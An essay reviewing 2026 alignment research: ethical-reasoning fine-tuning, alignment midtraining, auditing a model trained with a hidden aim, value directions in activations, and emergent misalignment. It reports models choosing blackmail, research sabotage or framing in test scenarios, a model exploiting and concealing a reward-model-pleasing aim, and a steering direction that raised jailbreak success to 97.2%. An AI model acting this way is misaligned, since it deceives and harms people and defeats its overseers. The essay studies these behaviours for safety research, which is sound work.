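If a model's conduct depends on how it explains its training data, adding good explanations to the data should improve it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, namely blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different data:

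| Training data | Amount | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

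Every example in the second row showed the right choice in a situation much like the test, but training on these examples helped only a little. To produce the reasoning in the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote the answers, then removed those instructions before training. The instructions may also have changed the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of giving reasons.

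The last row is stronger evidence of a learned principle. In those conversations the user had the dilemma and the model only gave advice, while in the test the model had to act itself. A habit such as "don't open the compromising email" couldn't transfer between the two. The quality of the advice also mattered. A final rewrite was meant to bring each answer closer to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Without that rewrite, the rate of misaligned choices was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment than the models trained on the temptations.

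Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The researchers argue that the models did more than learn to recite the documents, because models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve memory and conduct separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so part of what they had learned was information about a character called Claude.

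Models can also generalise from examples without explanations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models at OpenAI for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when hostile prompts were used to try to undo them. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda report in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) that fine-tuning on chats gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash traits that persisted in unfamiliar situations. The weak result in the second row of the table may therefore be due more to that set of examples than to a general limit of training on examples.

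### A charter for trading ships

Describing principles to a model is most useful if they still guide it in situations its training examples don't cover. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work. Others were trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Suppose one crew asks for 100 coins and has made nine voyages this year, and another asks for 150 and has made two. If both are qualified, a dispatcher following the charter would pick the second crew, while one maximising profit would pick the first.

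All the models then learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. The documents determined what the models learned from these examples. In test cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the charter-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained version chose profit 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the other motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and a stated preference for its rules over profit.

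The size of this reversal is less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, and so contain no evidence about which one to follow. If each of the 164 conflicting examples is only 1.1 times more likely under profit, together they multiply the odds of profit by about six million. Any good learner should then switch to profit, just as the CoinRun agent changed its behavior after training that included a few conflict cases. The continued praise for the charter is more worrying, because asking a model about its principles wouldn't have revealed the change.

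A second experiment by Baines and colleagues avoids this problem. They repeated part of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a 2026 study by Chloe Li and others, in which models read documents about their intended principles before learning from examples. This time, the examples supported the principles, apart from the 2% that were replaced with contrary ones. In Qwen2.5-32B, this replacement raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 6% to 31%. With the same replacement but without the documents, the rate was 65%. The documents therefore gave considerable protection, but the contrary examples still had an effect out of proportion to their share.

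Models followed rules less often when they hadn't been trained on examples of them. Baines and colleagues trained models on clear examples of five of the charter's seven deciding rules, so the models could learn the other two only from the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The effect shrank further when the researchers removed worked cases of the two rules from the documents. In a separate test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning models on some rules made them use the others less. The largest model's use of those other rules fell from 74.6% to 49.6%.

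The researchers used a simple fictional task and usually one training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods. But their result fits with OpenAI's earlier study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). As Baines and colleagues summarise it, the effects of such documents tended to disappear when the models were later trained to reason. Explanations seem to help most when later training is consistent with them.

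### A hidden aim with a known answer

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model an aim they had chosen, as the CoinRun experimenters had done with their agent. They taught it 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) lists some of these claims, including that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate, and that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin.

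The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed flaws, and it also exploited others that it had learned about but never practised exploiting. Separate habits wouldn't produce this, because putting chocolate in a recipe gives no practice at avoiding a feature of Kotlin. The two behaviours have almost nothing in common except that reward models supposedly reward both. A model that has learned about the flaws and aims for a high score has a reason to do both.

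A simpler possibility is that the model learned to do whatever was on the list. To test this, one could give the model a new document reporting that reward models no longer favour chocolate and now favour cinnamon. A model that is trying to please them should switch to cinnamon, while one that follows the old list should keep adding chocolate. The ship charter study also trained models on part of a list and tested them on the rest, but they followed the untrained rules only part of the time. Perhaps models generalise better from part of a list when one purpose connects everything on it.

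Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal its aim, then had researchers try to discover it. *Diff Mining* describes a newer, automatic method that looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. In this model, these tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "AI", so the method found several flaws and the subject that connected them. An auditor would still have to work out from these words that the model was trying to please reward models, since a model that merely liked discussing reward models could produce the same list.

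### Finding values in a model's activations

An auditor might look for a value directly in the activations. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, did this for ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power and security. They gave models 26,334 questions from real conversations, and another model judged whether each answer expressed a given value. For each value, they calculated

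v = average activations for answers that express it − average activations for answers that don't

The result is a direction, a list of numbers that they could add to the model's activations to push it towards the value. They found an "intrinsic" direction from the model's ordinary answers and a "prompted" direction from its answers when it was told to prioritise the value.

The two directions partly overlap. To see what each could do alone, the researchers removed from each direction the part that pointed the same way as the other. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and measured its agreement with statements of each value. The table gives the average change over ten values and five languages:

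| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

To limit general damage to the model, the researchers kept the steering weak enough that scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than five points. Directions found in English also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. On a separate benchmark of power-seeking and ethical violations, the model behaved worse when steered toward power and better when steered toward benevolence.

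When the researchers subtracted each value's intrinsic direction from its prompted direction, the remainders were similar across all ten values. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the average remainder raised the success rate of one set of attempts to get harmful answers from 13.3% to 97.2%. So part of what looked like benevolence or security in the prompted directions was a general tendency to follow instructions.

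In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) looked in a language model's activations for signs of which of two values takes priority when they conflict. They wrote requests that put values in conflict, such as helpfulness and honesty when a user asks for a glowing review of a café they have never visited. Another model scored how well each answer preserved each value. From the activations, they learned one direction for each pair of values, then searched for a single shared axis on which every value had a position.

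Suppose honesty is at 0.3 on this axis, privacy at 0.25 and helpfulness at −0.5. The difference between two values' positions predicts which way to read or steer a conflict between them, even for a pair the researchers left out. An error of 0.1 would not change the order of honesty and helpfulness, which are 0.8 apart, but it could reverse honesty and privacy, which are only 0.05 apart. An early version of the method, which used few pairs, put honesty and privacy in the wrong order.

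For the left-out pairs, the readings ranked a violation of the stated priority above a non-violation 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. When Che and Wu used some labels from the target pair, they could predict violations from the activations before the model began its answer, with scores of 79% to 88%. A classifier given only the prompt's text scored 68% to 70%. When both methods could use the complete answer, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 87% to 92% for the activations and 83% to 86% for the text.

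They then steered Qwen2.5-7B along directions for eight pairs of values. Reversing the direction changed the balance between the two values by an average of 42.8 points for directions found without labels from the target pair, and by 59.0 points for directions found with them. Random directions of the same size changed it by 3.2 points on average, though some had large effects. Strong steering also made the answers less coherent.

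### What else a direction can carry

An average difference between two sets of answers includes everything that differs between them. Suppose 90 of 100 benevolent answers use caring words, compared with 20 of the other 100, and 60 recommend helping someone, compared with 40. The difference is 70 points for the words and 20 for the recommendation, so the resulting direction may change the model's tone much more than its advice. A judge reading the steered answers could easily mistake the change in tone for a change in advice.

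Han and colleagues found that their prompted direction for achievement raised the probability of words such as "success", while the intrinsic directions favoured a wider vocabulary. Some of the neurons behind the intrinsic directions also responded to descriptions of effort or setbacks that never mentioned achievement. This is some evidence that the intrinsic directions are more than word lists. The effect on power-seeking is stronger evidence because it concerns conduct as well as tone.

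A direction could also make a model play a benevolent character, or encode knowledge about benevolence. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Han and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the parts of the directions shared by the two methods, and it fitted the theory better than random arrangements did. But a model could learn how human values relate to one another without holding any of them.

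Che and Wu's judge scored what an answer provided rather than its caveats or stated intentions, which makes vocabulary a less likely explanation. But if all the values lie on one axis, steering for honesty over helpfulness pushes the model in almost the same direction as steering for privacy over autonomy. Directions for one pair of values did usually work on other pairs, changing the balance by more than 10 points in 86% of 90 comparisons. The axis may mostly represent general caution, and Che and Wu themselves describe it as a broad contrast with helpfulness. Any such caution goes beyond refusal, because most of the predictive signal survived when they removed a separate direction for refusing.

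Adding a direction to a model's activity shows only that the direction can affect behaviour. To test whether the model normally relies on it, a researcher could run the model on two requests that differ in one important fact, such as whether an elderly aunt understands the contract she is about to sign, then copy only the activity along the supposed value direction from one run into the other. If the model's decision changes to fit the request the activity came from, and its account of the facts stays the same, the direction probably carries something the model uses to choose. If only the tone changes, it probably doesn't. Che and Wu agree that their experiments haven't yet identified the mechanism the model normally uses.

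### A character, a set of habits or both

Training a model on insecure code also produces many other kinds of misconduct, an effect called emergent misalignment. Some researchers think this happens because fine-tuning gives the model a new character. They have found activation patterns that look like a misaligned persona and can be used to switch the misconduct on or off. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude behaved better under its own name than under other names, which also suggests that training attaches some conduct to a character.

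Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the evil-character account is too simple. A model with an evil character should give harmful answers even to prompts unlike its training data. Before fine-tuning, they used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data. After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

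The researchers calculated the correlation of −0.73 after averaging harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so the correlation across individual prompts is weaker and could be only about −0.23.

They also compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.745 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.082 with the instruction, which they take as evidence that the two are fundamentally different. But the correlation with the instruction varied widely between models, from −0.663 to +0.693. In Olmo 3.1, the two correlations were nearly the same, at −0.663 with the instruction and −0.645 after fine-tuning.

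Their experiment on directions is more convincing. An earlier study had found that models trained on different harmful datasets developed nearly the same misalignment direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for bad medical and financial advice, but found that the direction for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the medical direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.28%. If both datasets had created the same evil character in the same part of the model's internal representations, removing either direction should have reduced misaligned answers.

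A set of separate habits can't explain everything either. Habits might spread to similar situations, but they shouldn't turn a model that adds poison to fish recipes into one that gives harmful advice about making money at sea. They also don't explain why advising users about their dilemmas would stop a model from blackmailing someone when it faces a dilemma itself. To defend the idea, its supporters would have to find examples in the original training data that had already linked these behaviours.

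Dubiński and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a model learns different characters for different contexts. This fits the results with fish recipes, classroom code and the instructions that bring back the Hitler character. But it could fit almost any result, because a supporter can always suggest another cue afterwards. In a fair test, researchers would specify the cues in advance, perhaps using Li and colleagues' distances, and include unrelated prompts of similar length and style. If the unrelated prompts produced as much misconduct as the predicted cues, the contexts would not explain the misconduct. The characters would be unnecessary if each cue produced only the behaviour from its own training examples.
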